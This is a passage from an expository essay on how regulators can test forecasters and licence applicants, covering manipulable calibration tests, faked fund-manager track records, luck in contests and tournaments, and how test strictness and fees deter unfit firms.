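Hart's proof uses an imaginary game between the forecaster and a rainmaker, who chooses the weather to make the forecaster look bad. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's plan, including the odds of any dice the rainmaker rolls, could easily do well by announcing the true probability of rain each day. The rest follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Under this theorem, a player who can secure a result against any plan known in advance also has a random strategy that secures the same result without knowing the plan.

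Very little of this depends on calibration. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended the argument to every test that ends after a finite number of observations and passes a true expert with high probability, say 95%, whatever the truth is. As Foster and Vohra explain it, the proof goes like this:

1. Treat the test as a game against Nature, which the forecaster wins by passing.
2. Nature may choose at random among possible truths. But a random choice among truths is itself a possible truth. If Nature tosses a coin to decide whether tomorrow's chance of rain is 70% or 30%, the chance of rain is 50%.
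3. A forecaster who knew Nature's random plan would therefore be a true expert, and would pass 95% of the time.
4. By a more general minimax theorem, one random strategy passes 95% of the time whatever Nature does.

An impostor can pass even a simple test based on one event. Suppose the official rejects anyone who gave less than a 5% chance to what happened. A true expert fails at most 5% of the time, but an impostor who says 50% never fails. Rejecting everyone who says 50% would also reject true experts whenever 50% is correct.

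*Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) reaches the same conclusion for experts who submit a whole theory in advance. Keeping the test secret doesn't help either. The impostor can treat a secret test as a random mixture of tests that each pass true experts. That mixture also passes true experts, so the proof still applies.

Setting a published benchmark to beat doesn't help either. Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, considers an official who passes any theory that gave the actual results a higher probability than the benchmark did. Ten yes-or-no results can come out in 1,024 possible sequences. The impostor picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others a slightly higher probability than the benchmark does. This theory fails only if the excluded sequence occurs, so the impostor passes 99.9% of the time.

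There are ways around this problem, but they have drawbacks. One way is to remove the deadline. In an example from Pomatto's lectures, a forecaster submits a theory about the colours of swans. The official finds a number *n* for which the theory gives less than a 5% chance that the first *n* swans are white and a black one appears later, and rejects the theory if that happens. A true expert fails less than 5% of the time. An impostor who picks a theory at random from a list is certain to fail if the first black swan appears after the largest *n* for any theory on the list. But if the swans stay white, the official never rejects anyone. Foster and Vohra note that tests of this kind can take an extremely long time to reject an ignorant forecaster.

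This test also depends on what a theory would predict after events that may never occur. According to *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008), every test that ignorant forecasters can't pass must use such predictions.

The impossibility result also shows only that a winning strategy exists, not that a real applicant could work it out. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test, devised by Vohra and Lance Fortnow, that an impostor can pass only by factoring large numbers, a task so hard that commercial encryption relies on its difficulty. But a calibration test gives no such protection, because anyone can follow Pomatto's recipe with a pencil and a pair of dice.

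The theorem is also less damaging to regulatory licensing because it requires that a true expert pass the test whatever the truth is. It applies fully to an official who knows nothing about the subject and wants almost no false rejections, whereas a real regulator knows some engineering and accepts some false rejections.

### What a second forecaster adds

Suppose a machine has an equal chance of being worn or sound each month. A worn machine fails 90% of the time and a sound one 10%. An expert can tell whether the machine is worn, but neither the official nor the impostor can.

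The impostor forecasts a 50% chance of failure every month. Judged on its own, this forecast can't be faulted, because the record of failures looks exactly like a series of coin tosses. Any test that passes true experts must also pass the impostor, because a true expert would give the same forecast if the failures really were random.

An official who compares the impostor with an expert can see that the impostor was missing something. The expert gives the machine a 90% chance of failing in some months and a 10% chance in others, and the machine fails at those rates.

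Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, explain why comparing forecasters reverses the impossibility result. With one forecaster, a random choice among possible truths is itself a possible truth, which is the second step of Sandroni's proof. When one of the forecasters being compared knows which truth Nature chose, the proof fails because the official can no longer average the possible truths.

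Their test compares likelihoods. For each forecaster, the official multiplies the probabilities that the forecaster gave to what happened, and the forecaster with the larger product wins. In the machine example, the odds in the expert's favour rise by a factor of 1.8 whenever the result that the expert thought likely occurs, and fall by a factor of 5 when it doesn't. On average they reach 100 to 1 after about 13 months.

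Randomising doesn't help the impostor here. If the true chance is *p* and the impostor says *q*, the impostor's odds change by a factor of *q*/*p* with probability *p*, and by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) with probability 1 − *p*. The average factor is *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1, whatever *q* is. The odds start at 1 and stay at 1 on average, so the impostor has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching odds of 100 to 1 in their favour over a true expert.

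Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a different method, cross-calibration. The official groups the months by the combination of forecasts made, then checks each forecaster's calibration within each group. Suppose one forecaster repeatedly puts the chance of rising unemployment at 40% in months when another puts it at 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so at least one of them must fail. In the machine example, the impostor who forecasts 50% passes ordinary calibration but fails cross-calibration, because the machine failed 90% of the time in one group of months and 10% in the other.

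A true expert is certain to pass cross-calibration in the long run, whatever the others do. If a true expert is present, a false one fails under all but a small (in the topological sense) set of possible truths. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test guarantees less about how many possible truths would make the false expert fail, but it has a fixed time limit. By then, the official has probably identified the true expert, unless the false expert's forecasts were close to the true expert's in all but a fixed number of periods.

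### How long does a verdict take?

The length of a likelihood comparison depends on how far apart the forecasts are and how often anything happens. If one forecaster gives the true chance *p* and the rival says *q*, the average number of observations needed for odds of 100 to 1 is roughly

ln(100) / [*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))].

| True chance | Rival's forecast | Observations needed |
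|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 56 |
| 10% | 20% | 126 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 680 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 15,000 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 330 |

The last three rows could describe the yearly chance of a reactor disaster, with each observation being a reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). If the true chance is 0.1% and the rival says 1%, each safe year raises the odds in favour of the true figure by only 0.9%. Reaching 100 to 1 takes about 509 safe years in a row, and a single accident cancels out about 254 of them. A fleet of a hundred similar reactors would reach those odds in about seven years, but a single new plant would take centuries.

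In the last row, the true chance is 1% and the rival is the overconfident one. This comparison needs fewer years but almost always needs at least three accidents, so the official learns which applicant understated the danger only through the kind of disaster that the selection was supposed to prevent.

Officials could ask about more common events instead, such as pump failures or unplanned shutdowns. The second row of the table suggests this would be several times faster. But a firm that forecasts pump failures well may still not know how often several failures will combine into a disaster.

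### From forecasters to applicants

In these models, both forecasters predict the same events. But real applicants mostly know about their own machines, and a firm that forecasts failures at its own plant can also influence whether they happen. A fair comparison would have to ask every applicant the same questions about events that none of them controls, such as how a government test rig will perform.

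Applicants would also have to submit sealed forecasts at the same time. *Calibeating* (2022) shows that a forecaster with no expertise can be calibrated and outscore a rival who has some. Suppose that when an expert forecasts 90%, the event happens 75% of the time. Someone who sees the expert's forecasts first can say 75% instead and get a better score. Sealed forecasts don't stop all copying, because an impostor can repeat what the expert said last month if the true chance hardly changes. This does little harm while the expert is still around, but an impostor who wins the only licence will have nobody left to copy.

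A bigger weakness is that a comparison picks the better forecaster even if both are bad. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) shows that the likelihood comparison is essentially the only one that meets a few reasonable requirements, such as ignoring the forecasters' names. It also gives an example where the chance of rain is always 50%, but one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. The comparison favours the first, although both are wrong. The odds reach 100 to 1 after about nine days, by the same arithmetic as before, so the official would quickly become very confident in a mistaken forecaster.

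If all the applicants are ignorant, they may be able to fool a comparison as easily as a pass mark. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, Sandroni and Olszewski proved this in *Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (2009) for tests meant to select a forecaster who knows the truth. When nobody knows it, the forecasters can pass with false forecasts whatever happens, even without coordinating. Feinberg and Stewart avoid this with a stricter form of cross-calibration, in which two ignorant forecasters almost never pass together. But their test can wrongly reject an expert, for instance one whose correct forecasts get closer and closer to the edge of one of the ranges into which the official sorts them.

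Even the strict test assumes that the forecasters randomise separately. If they use the same random draws, they can act as one forecaster and all pass. Colluding against a likelihood comparison is simpler, since two firms that agree to always give the same forecasts will always score equally. Firms in a small industry that hire from each other and use the same safety models might give much the same forecasts without any agreement.

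Comparing applicants is less reliable when the number of places is fixed. In *On comparison of experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) prove that a test that compares two forecasters and never picks the wrong one must sometimes refuse to decide, for example when the two forecasts differ only for a while. An official who must award one licence can't refuse to decide, so has to accept some risk of picking the wrong firm. Kavaler and Smorodinsky also point out that an early deadline can count against a forecaster who has the right model but is still estimating its parameters.

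Finally, a firm can understand a risk without caring about it. Suppose firm C correctly estimates its chance of disaster at 10%, while A estimates its own at 2% when it is really 1%. If C also does better on the common questions, it wins the forecasting contest despite being the most dangerous of the three firms. The penniless contractor in the procurement example could forecast its own accidents perfectly and still have no reason to prevent them. Forecasting tests are therefore better for finding out what a firm knows than for deciding whether to trust it.

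### Making a single-applicant test work

An official with only one applicant can avoid the impossibility result by limiting the theories that the applicant may offer. Pomatto's 2021 paper calls the set of permitted theories a paradigm. A paradigm is testable if some test that ends in finite time almost always passes a true expert, and no strategy guarantees an impostor more than a small chance of passing it.

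Suppose the rules allow only theories in which a part's chance of failure is the same in every trial, so the applicant names one number. The official invents a rival that initially assigns equal probability to every number from 0 to 100% and updates those probabilities from the results. The applicant passes if its number gave the record a higher probability than the rival did. If the true chance is 70% and the part fails in 70 of 100 trials, an expert who says 70% beats the rival by about 9 to 1, while an impostor who says 50% loses by about 400 to 1. To pass, an impostor would have to name a number between about 60% and 79%, and that range narrows as the record grows.

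The test works because an impostor can no longer pass by submitting an average of the theories. The learner's forecasts shift as results come in, so they break the rule that the chance is constant, and an applicant may not submit them. Pomatto proves in general that a paradigm is testable exactly when some average of its theories produces forecasts far from those of every theory in it.

Some restrictions are too weak. An impostor can still pass if the only rule is that the first forecast must be below 25% or above 75%. Foster and Vohra describe a restriction that does work, which is that the world has regular patterns a forecaster can learn from data. In their test, each applicant must name a date by which it will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply.

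If the truth lies outside the paradigm, the official rejects every true expert. This risk seems small for a mature component with decades of data. It is much larger for a new technology, because engineers may not yet know whether the failure rate is constant, falls with experience or rises sharply when the design is scaled up.

A regulator with its own risk model can compare an expert's forecasts with its own, as the tester does in Stewart's (2009) *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*. To pass, the expert must assign a higher likelihood to the data than the tester does, and the expert's forecasts must not converge too quickly on the tester's. Without the second condition, an impostor could disagree until it got ahead by luck and then copy the tester forever. The test fails true experts only when the tester would learn the truth quickly alone and so hardly needs them. But the tester has to start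 with enough uncertainty. If it considers only two theories possible, and equally likely, an impostor can pick one and pass about half the time.

In *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, Deb, Pai and Said (2018) have the more modest aim of finding the test that best separates good forecasters from bad ones, even if it makes many mistakes. In their basic model, the forecaster privately receives a series of clues about an event with two possible outcomes, and a good forecaster's clues are more accurate. The official decides whether to hire the forecaster after seeing their reports and the outcome.

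A bad forecaster can fake consistency by repeating the same report. Consistency would be useful evidence if the official could see the clues directly, because accurate clues tend to agree with each other. Deb and colleagues prove that, among rules that don't hire at random, the best one ignores consistency, asks for a single prediction at a well-chosen time, and hires the forecaster if that prediction is right.

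The timing matters because bad forecasters catch up as clues accumulate. Suppose each clue is about the outcome itself and is right 80% of the time for a good forecaster and 60% for a bad one. After one clue, the good forecaster is 20 percentage points more likely to predict correctly. The gap peaks at 26 points after five clues, when the good forecaster is right 94% of the time and the bad one 68%. After 51 clues it is only about 7 points, because by then both are usually right.

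Even at the best moment, this test is weak. If good and bad forecasters are equally common, 58% of those who pass are good, compared with 50% of all applicants. The test would be useless for a yearly disaster risk of 0.1%, because both good and bad applicants would predict no disaster and almost always be right. The official would have to ask about something in real doubt, such as whether a new design will pass a demanding trial.

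## Do contests and past results reward skill or risk-taking?

An official could look at what applicants have achieved instead of asking them for forecasts. Five years of running a similar plant without an accident, or a win in a trial against rivals, seems better evidence than a written plan. But an unskilled firm can sometimes get the same results by taking risks that happen not to go wrong.

Economists have studied this problem most closely in fund management, where investors choose managers largely on past returns and managers can take almost any kind of risk.

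### How to fake a good record

Foster and Young (2007), in *Hedge Fund Wizards*, describe an imaginary manager called Oz, who has $100 million of investors' money and no talent for investing. Oz chooses an event with a 10% chance of happening in the coming year, such as a large fall in the stock market, and does the following:

1. Oz sells 110 million options at 10 cents each, which brings in $11 million. Each option pays its holder $1 if the event happens.
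2. Oz puts $110 million into Treasury bills at 4% interest, which is enough to pay the option holders, and spends the last $1 million on an office and staff.
3. If the event doesn't happen, the fund has made $15.4 million. Oz takes 2% of the original fund and 20% of the profit above 4%, or $4.28 million in all.
4. If the event happens, the option holders take $110 million and the investors lose nearly everything.

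Before fees, the investors would have done about as well on average with Treasury bills alone. But Oz has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of going five years without the event and looking like a brilliant investor throughout. Suppose one manager in ten is truly skilled and always has a clean record, while the other nine copy Oz. A clean five-year record then raises the chance that a manager is skilled from 10% to only 16%.

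The trick works for other records too. Anyone who can make fair bets can multiply their money by *x* with probability 1/*x* and lose it all otherwise, since this leaves the average outcome unchanged. A manager can therefore beat the benchmark by 10% in one year with probability 1/1.1, or 91%, and do so ten years running with probability 1/1.1^10, or 38.6%. Modest success is the easiest to fake because the probability falls as the target return rises. In *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), Foster and Young prove that an unskilled manager can match any series of excess returns with a probability of at least one divided by the compound excess return, without knowing how the skilled manager earns them.

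A reactor company can do something similar to selling options by spending less on a safety system that matters only in a rare emergency. Its costs are lower every year, and in most years there is no emergency. The company may even get better terms than Oz, who has to take risks at the market price, because outsiders bear most of the loss from an accident.

This can happen without dishonesty. Foster and Young point out that a manager who sincerely expects to beat the market and has a run of luck is just as bad for investors as a con artist.

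### Deferred bonuses, clawbacks and penalties

Paying managers differently, for instance by holding back their bonuses until the end, can still richly reward those who add nothing. Foster and Young consider a $100 million fund that appears to earn 10% a year on top of a safe 5%. If it survives for ten years, the manager's deferred bonus is $43.3 million. They call this the expected bonus in their draft, but they leave out the 61.4% chance that the fund crashes first. Allowing for that, the unskilled manager expects about $16.7 million, plus the management fees collected before then.

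A clawback, which takes back past bonuses after a loss, has much the same effect as deferral, and it takes nothing from a manager whose gamble never fails.

Making managers invest their own money in the fund doesn't help either, because the gamble is fair and so costs them nothing on average. They may also be able to cancel the risk to their stake with private trades.

A penalty that keeps out unskilled managers who care only about average earnings also keeps out skilled ones. Suppose a manager must deposit $10 million for ten years and loses it if the fund crashes. For simplicity, count only gains above the safe return. A skilled manager could have turned the deposit into $25.9 million by investing it privately, and so won't take the job for a fee below $15.9 million. At that fee, an unskilled manager has a 38.6% chance of gaining $15.9 million and a 61.4% chance of losing $10 million, and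 so breaks even on average, which means that any higher fee attracts both kinds of manager.

In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), Foster and Young conclude that unskilled managers can capture a sizeable share of the fees despite deferral, clawbacks and penalties.

The argument about penalties may not apply to dangerous technologies, because it relies on the skilled manager having an unusually profitable use for the deposit. A careful reactor company might have no such use for its money, so the deposit would cost it little while still putting a careless rival's money at risk. Foster and Young also note that a cautious impostor can spread the risk by running several funds with independent gambles, which is harder to do with reactors. But the penalty still has to be large enough to deter carelessness, and a firm with too few assets can't pay it.

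Real fund managers seem to earn a lot from temporary success. Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2021), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, find that over 22 years, hedge funds' incentive fees came to about 50% of their overall profits, although the average contract set a rate of around 20%. They attribute this gap to several causes, including investors who chase high returns and funds that close after losses. These findings show that pay can differ greatly from lifetime results, but not how many managers were faking skill.

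Foster and Young conclude that skilled managers need to reveal their strategies and risks, because returns alone can't distinguish them from impostors. An investor who saw the accounts of Oz, their example of an impostor, would find only Treasury bills and a huge promise to pay if the market fell. The same reasoning suggests that a regulator should inspect a firm's designs and safety procedures as well as its accident record. However, the regulator has to understand what it sees, and Foster and Young warn that a manager can disguise this kind of gamble.

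### When only first place pays

Ranking the applicants makes gambling more attractive, because when only the winner gets a prize, finishing last is no worse than finishing second.

Hvide and Kristiansen (2000), in *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, model an organiser who wants to choose an able contestant but sees only the ranking. Each contestant knows their own ability and chooses a safe or a risky approach. In their main example, half of the potential contestants are able, and the results are as follows:

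| Contestant | Safe approach | Risky approach |
|---|---|---|
| Able | Good result | Best result 25% of the time, worst result 75% |
| Less able | Fair result | Best result 20% of the time, worst result 80% |

With two contestants, everyone plays safe. A less able contestant who plays safe wins 25% of the time, because there is a 50% chance that the other is also less able, and they then tie and are equally likely to win. Gambling would succeed only 20% of the time. An able contestant wins 75% of the time.

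With three contestants, a less able one who plays safe against safe rivals wins only about 8% of the time, so gambling is now the better choice. Able contestants still play safe, but the chance that the winner is able is only 66.5%. If everyone had kept playing safe, adding the third contestant would have raised that chance to 87.5%. (The working paper gives 97/200, or 48.5%, instead of 66.5%, which is inconsistent with its own winning chances for each contestant.)

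With an unlimited number of contestants, everyone gambles, and the winner is able 56% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% from choosing at random.

A more able pool of contestants can also make the selection worse. In the two-person contest, the less able contestants start to gamble once more than 60% of potential contestants are able. As the share passes that point, the chance that an able contestant wins drops from 84% to 74%. In simulations with a continuous range of results, Hvide and Kristiansen found that having more contestants or better ones could still make the selection worse.

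The model leaves out effort, so it doesn't count any benefit from people working harder when they compete. It also assumes the organiser can't see which approach a contestant took. But its main mechanism seems likely to be common. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) similarly argues that large prizes and long odds encourage risk-taking, particularly among weaker competitors.

### The best result may not come from the best firm

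In a large field, variability can matter more than average performance. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, trace this point to a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March. Suppose steady firms have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and erratic firms have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. An erratic firm is about 17 times as likely as a steady one to score above 4. If winning takes a score that high, the winner will probably be an erratic firm, even though erratic firms perform worse on average.

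Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, argue that top performers can be less able on average than those just below them. In their model, as Liu and Tsay explain it, some people work in conditions where early luck builds on itself, as when a song gains listeners because it is already popular. Extreme success then indicates those conditions more than skill.

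In a simple example of how this can happen, half of all firms are skilled, and half of each group work in a stable market, where 80% of skilled firms and 20% of unskilled ones do well. The rest work in a volatile market, where 30% of skilled firms and 25% of unskilled ones do spectacularly and the others fail. Skilled firms therefore make up 80% of those that do well but only about 55% of those that do spectacularly.

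Liu and Tsay describe a study of 8,297 acts in the US pop charts from 1980 to 2008. It found that acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to get no higher than about 40th to 45th place. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects for their next single.

Unlike many engineering results, chart success depends heavily on word of mouth. If each firm's result is its skill plus luck drawn from the same normal distribution, the top performer is still the best choice on average. An official therefore needs to know where the luck comes from before treating an exceptional result as weaker evidence of skill.

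### Who wins a forecasting tournament?

Luck can decide a contest even when nobody gambles on purpose. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated a tournament in which 300 contestants gave probabilities for 100 events, whose true probabilities ran from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 percentage points. The best contestant was almost exactly right every time, and the worst was off by 30 percentage points. Chance decided whether each forecast was too high or too low.

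In one-on-one comparisons, a forecaster whose typical error was five points smaller got the better score about 75% of the time. But the tournament winner was most often around the 100th most accurate of the 300 forecasters, and the best forecasters never won.

Suppose 100 events each have a 50% chance of happening, and forecasters are scored by the sum of their squared errors, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores 25. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random scores 26 on average, but that score varies by about 1 either way, so the contestant has around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With twenty such contestants, the chance that at least one does so is 96%. The most accurate forecasters make nearly the same predictions and get nearly the same score, while the scores of less accurate ones vary enough that one of them can win by luck.

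The result depends on some contestants being close to perfect. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, better forecasters became more likely to win, although less so than one might expect. Aldous also assumed in the simulation that contestants make independent errors, but real forecasters read the same news and often make the same mistakes. Aldous cites evidence that real tournaments do find some skill. The forecasters one research project labeled "superforecasters" stayed accurate for two more years.

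A winner-takes-all prize also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, a 20% chance by that forecaster's own estimate. Claiming 95% instead would raise that chance to 80%, because the first forecaster would then win if the event happens.

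Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results, said he modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

An applicant for a dangerous project could exaggerate in the same way by claiming near-certainty that its prototype will pass a test.

### When strategies play against each other

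In some trials, a strategy's score also depends on which rivals it meets. The best-known examples are the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in print in 1980. Each program played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against the others. In each round, both programs got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other got none.

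The first tournament had 14 entries and a program that moved at random. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It won again in the second tournament, against 61 other entries from people who had been able to study the first result.

Tit for Tat's success was fairly robust. Axelrod re-ran the second tournament with six different mixes of opponents, and it won five times and came second once. But he also found that a more forgiving program, Tit for Two Tats, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. Someone entered it in the second, and it came 24th, partly because other programs exploited its leniency.

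The same program can win or lose a tournament depending on which other programs enter. If three copies of Tit for Tat and one program that always defects play each other for 200 rounds per match, each Tit for Tat scores 1,399 points in total and the defector scores 612. If two programs that always cooperate join, each Tit for Tat scores 2,599, but the defector wins with 2,612 by exploiting the cooperators.

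The winner also depends on the scoring. In the original field of four, the defector beats each Tit for Tat by 204 points to 199. If the organiser counted matches won instead of points, the defector would come first. Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent in a single match, because it never defects more often than its opponent. In 2015 Amnon Rapoport, Darryl Seale and Andrew Colman reanalysed data from the first tournament and found that Tit for Tat's success depended on the tournament's format, the definition of winning and the payoffs.

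An entrant can also change the set of competitors. In a 2004 re-run of the tournament, a team from the University of Southampton entered dozens of programs that recognised each other by their opening moves. Some then took low scores so that others would get high ones, and the team took the top three places. A firm that could enter several subsidiaries in a trial might do the same.

### Longer trials, near misses and drawing lots

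Longer trials reduce the role of ordinary luck. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) calculates that a forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions with even odds, but only a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won a university forecasting tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by an average of 0.002 points per match. A reliable win would have required a margin of about 0.02, so MacKay attributes the win to luck.

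The risk of a rare disaster is harder to judge from past results. If the yearly risk is 10%, it takes 22 years for the chance of a clean record to fall below 10%, and if the yearly risk is 1%, it takes 230 years. More rounds of selection can even be harmful. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, shows that the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall, even in a simple model where performance is skill plus noise.

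Counting near misses gives the official more evidence. Suppose a plant has one emergency a year on average, and one emergency in ten becomes a disaster. The plant has a 61% chance of going five years without a disaster, but less than a 1% chance of going five years without an emergency.

However, a firm that loses marks for near misses has a reason to hide them, and it often knows about them before anyone else does. The official also has to know what counts as a near miss. In Project Syndicate's version of the Oz story, *Hedge funds the sting is in the tail*, the investors lose everything if the US stock market falls by more than 20% in a year, while Oz keeps the fees from earlier years. A fall of 18% would be a near miss, but only someone who had seen Oz's strategy would know that.

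The organiser could also draw lots among the high scorers, so that coming first is worth no more than coming second. If the organiser of Hvide and Kristiansen's three-entrant contest tosses a coin between the top two, a less able contestant has a 21% chance of winning by playing safe and only 10% by gambling, so everyone plays safe. The organiser then picks an able contestant 69% of the time, compared with 66.5% when the top scorer always wins. However, Witkowski and colleagues warn that rewarding everyone above a cut-off still encourages gaming. Drawing lots also can't distinguish Oz from a skilled manager if both have clean records.

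### Keeping forecasters honest

MacKay recommends collecting all the forecasts in advance, because forecasters who are behind otherwise start to gamble near the end. To keep forecasters honest, their reward should also rise in proportion to their score. An official can easily do this with money, but can't divide an exclusive licence in proportion to scores.

Witkowski and colleagues solve this by making the reward a chance of winning. They prove that no contest without a random element can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. In their first design, which they call ELF, each of *n* forecasters gets a score between 0 and 1, and wins with probability

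1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others).

The score is 1 minus the squared error. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning by honestly reporting 80% and a 48.5% chance by claiming 100%.

Encouraging honest forecasts leaves the contest close to a plain lottery. Under ELF, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, where *n* is the number of forecasters, so even a perfect forecaster among ten has at most a 20% chance. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other contest that encourages honest forecasts is reliably better than ELF at picking the more accurate forecaster.

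Their second design, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100%, but it can do so very slowly. In MacKay's comparison, the perfect forecaster would win each lottery only 50.5% of the time and would need about 40,000 events to beat the rival 98% of the time, compared with 400 under ordinary scoring.

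I-ELF also requires the events to be independent. The results of a hundred tests of the same valve design may all depend on a single flaw, and a forecaster who guesses correctly about that flaw could win most of the lotteries.

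## How strict must a licensing test be to deter unfit applicants?

An unfit firm will pass almost any test now and then, by luck or, as with the forecasting tests, by strategy. A regulator can live with that if unfit firms don't find it worth trying. An unfit firm that cares about average profit stays away when

chance of passing × value of the licence < cost of applying.

If the licence is worth 1 billion and the test costs 50 million, unfit firms must have less than a 5% chance of passing to be deterred. At 4%, an unfit firm would pay 50 million for an average return of 40 million.

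Suppose 20 fit firms and 1,000 unfit ones could apply, and the test passes 80% of the fit and 4% of the unfit. If testing were free, everyone would apply and the regulator would license 16 fit firms and 40 unfit ones. If each firm had to pay 50 million to be tested, the unfit firms would stay away and the regulator would license only the 16 fit firms.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) models a regulator who announces a test and a firm that decides whether to pay for it. Only the firm knows whether its product is good. If a bad product's chance of passing is below the ratio of the test's cost to the value of approval, no firm will submit one. Even a regulator who assumes the worst about every product, and would normally have to reject them all, can then approve whatever passes.

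A less pessimistic regulator should make the test slightly easier. Some unfit firms then apply, but they are only slightly unfit, and more fit firms pass. The case for leniency is weaker if unfit firms are much more dangerous than fit ones and few firms fall in between.

Deterrence can also fail when a firm is unsure of its own product and the possible reward is very large. In Tetenov's example, a trial costs 0.5 and a product with no effect would earn its maker 1, so the rule allows such a product a 50% chance of passing. One firm thinks its product is 90% likely to be harmful and earn nothing, and 10% likely to be excellent and earn 10. The firm expects to gain 0.34 by applying, while the regulator expects to lose 0.06. This exception could matter a lot, because many high-risk technologies offer a small chance of an enormous profit.

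### More valuable licences

*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) estimates that the rule would allow a pass rate of about 15% for useless drugs in an average Phase III trial, the last large trial before approval. The usual 5% is therefore stricter than necessary for the average drug, but it can be too lenient when approval is worth much more. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates et al., 2022) gives the example of a $10 million trial that a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. The drug's maker expects to lose $5 million if approval is worth $100 million, but to gain $40 million if it is worth $1 billion.

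A more valuable technology needs a stricter test or a more expensive application to deter unfit firms. Suppose test scores follow a normal distribution and fit firms score 2.5 standard deviations higher than unfit ones on average. If the licence is worth 1 billion and the test costs applicants 50 million, the pass rate for unfit firms has to be below 5%, and at that standard 80% of fit firms pass. If the licence is worth 10 billion and the test still costs 50 million, the pass rate for unfit firms has to be below 0.5%, and only 47% of fit firms pass.

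The regulator can avoid these false rejections by requiring about 1.7 times as much data, at a cost of about 84 million. The test can then pass 80% of fit firms and only 0.84% of unfit ones, a rate just low enough to deter unfit firms from applying. Alternatively, the regulator can keep the original test and add a fee of 450 million.

Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) study how strict a test should be when approving unfit applicants and rejecting fit ones both matter (*Strategic Hypothesis Testing*). They find a critical level of strictness that the regulator can compute. On either side of that level, the rate of each error only rises or only falls as the standard tightens. They checked the model against public data on drug approvals.

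### Fit firms that can't afford to apply

A rich firm can risk a large fee more easily than a poorer one. Suppose again that the licence is worth 1 billion and the test costs 50 million, and that firms have logarithmic utility, a standard assumption that each extra million matters less the more a firm has. A firm with 1 billion applies if its chance of passing exceeds about 7%. A firm with 60 million would have only 10 million left if it failed, so it applies only if its chance exceeds 39%. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* also notes that some fit applicants may stay out because they dislike risk, and *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) adds attitudes to risk to the same game.

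Borrowing has the opposite effect. If 40 of the 50 million comes from lenders who get nothing back when the firm fails, the owners risk only 10 million. An unfit firm will then apply even if its chance of passing is just over 1%. To deter it, the regulator has to consider what the owners stand to lose rather than the price of the test.

A fee can replace the test only if fit firms gain more from a licence than unfit ones. Tetenov shows that the regulator could then ignore the test results and require applicants to spend as much as the licence would be worth to a firm on the borderline between fit and unfit. In the three-firm example, the licence was worth 150 to dangerous firm C but only 100 to safe firm A, so any fee that kept C out would keep A out too.

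A fee combined with a test can deter C but not A, even if the test is poor. Suppose A passes 60% of the time and C 30%. With an application fee of 50, A expects a profit of 10 and C a loss of 5. For such a fee to exist, A must be more than 1.5 times as likely to pass as C, because C values the licence 1.5 times as much. An auction can't achieve this because bidders pay only if they win, whereas licence applicants pay before they know the result. However, the regulator still rejects A 40% of the time.

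### What an application reveals

*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) studies a regulator who takes into account that the decision to apply is itself evidence.

Suppose a licence is worth 1 billion, applying costs 200 million, and fit firms pass 80% of the time while unfit firms pass 5% of the time. A firm needs at least a 20% chance of passing to break even, so it applies only if it thinks it is at least 20% likely to be fit. If firms judge themselves correctly, a firm that applies and passes is at least 80% likely to be fit. The regulator can calculate this minimum without knowing the mix of firms in the industry. If applying cost only 50 million, even a firm sure that it was unfit would break even, so the regulator would learn nothing from a firm's decision to apply.

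The weak point is that an application reveals what the firm believes, and overconfident firms will pay too.

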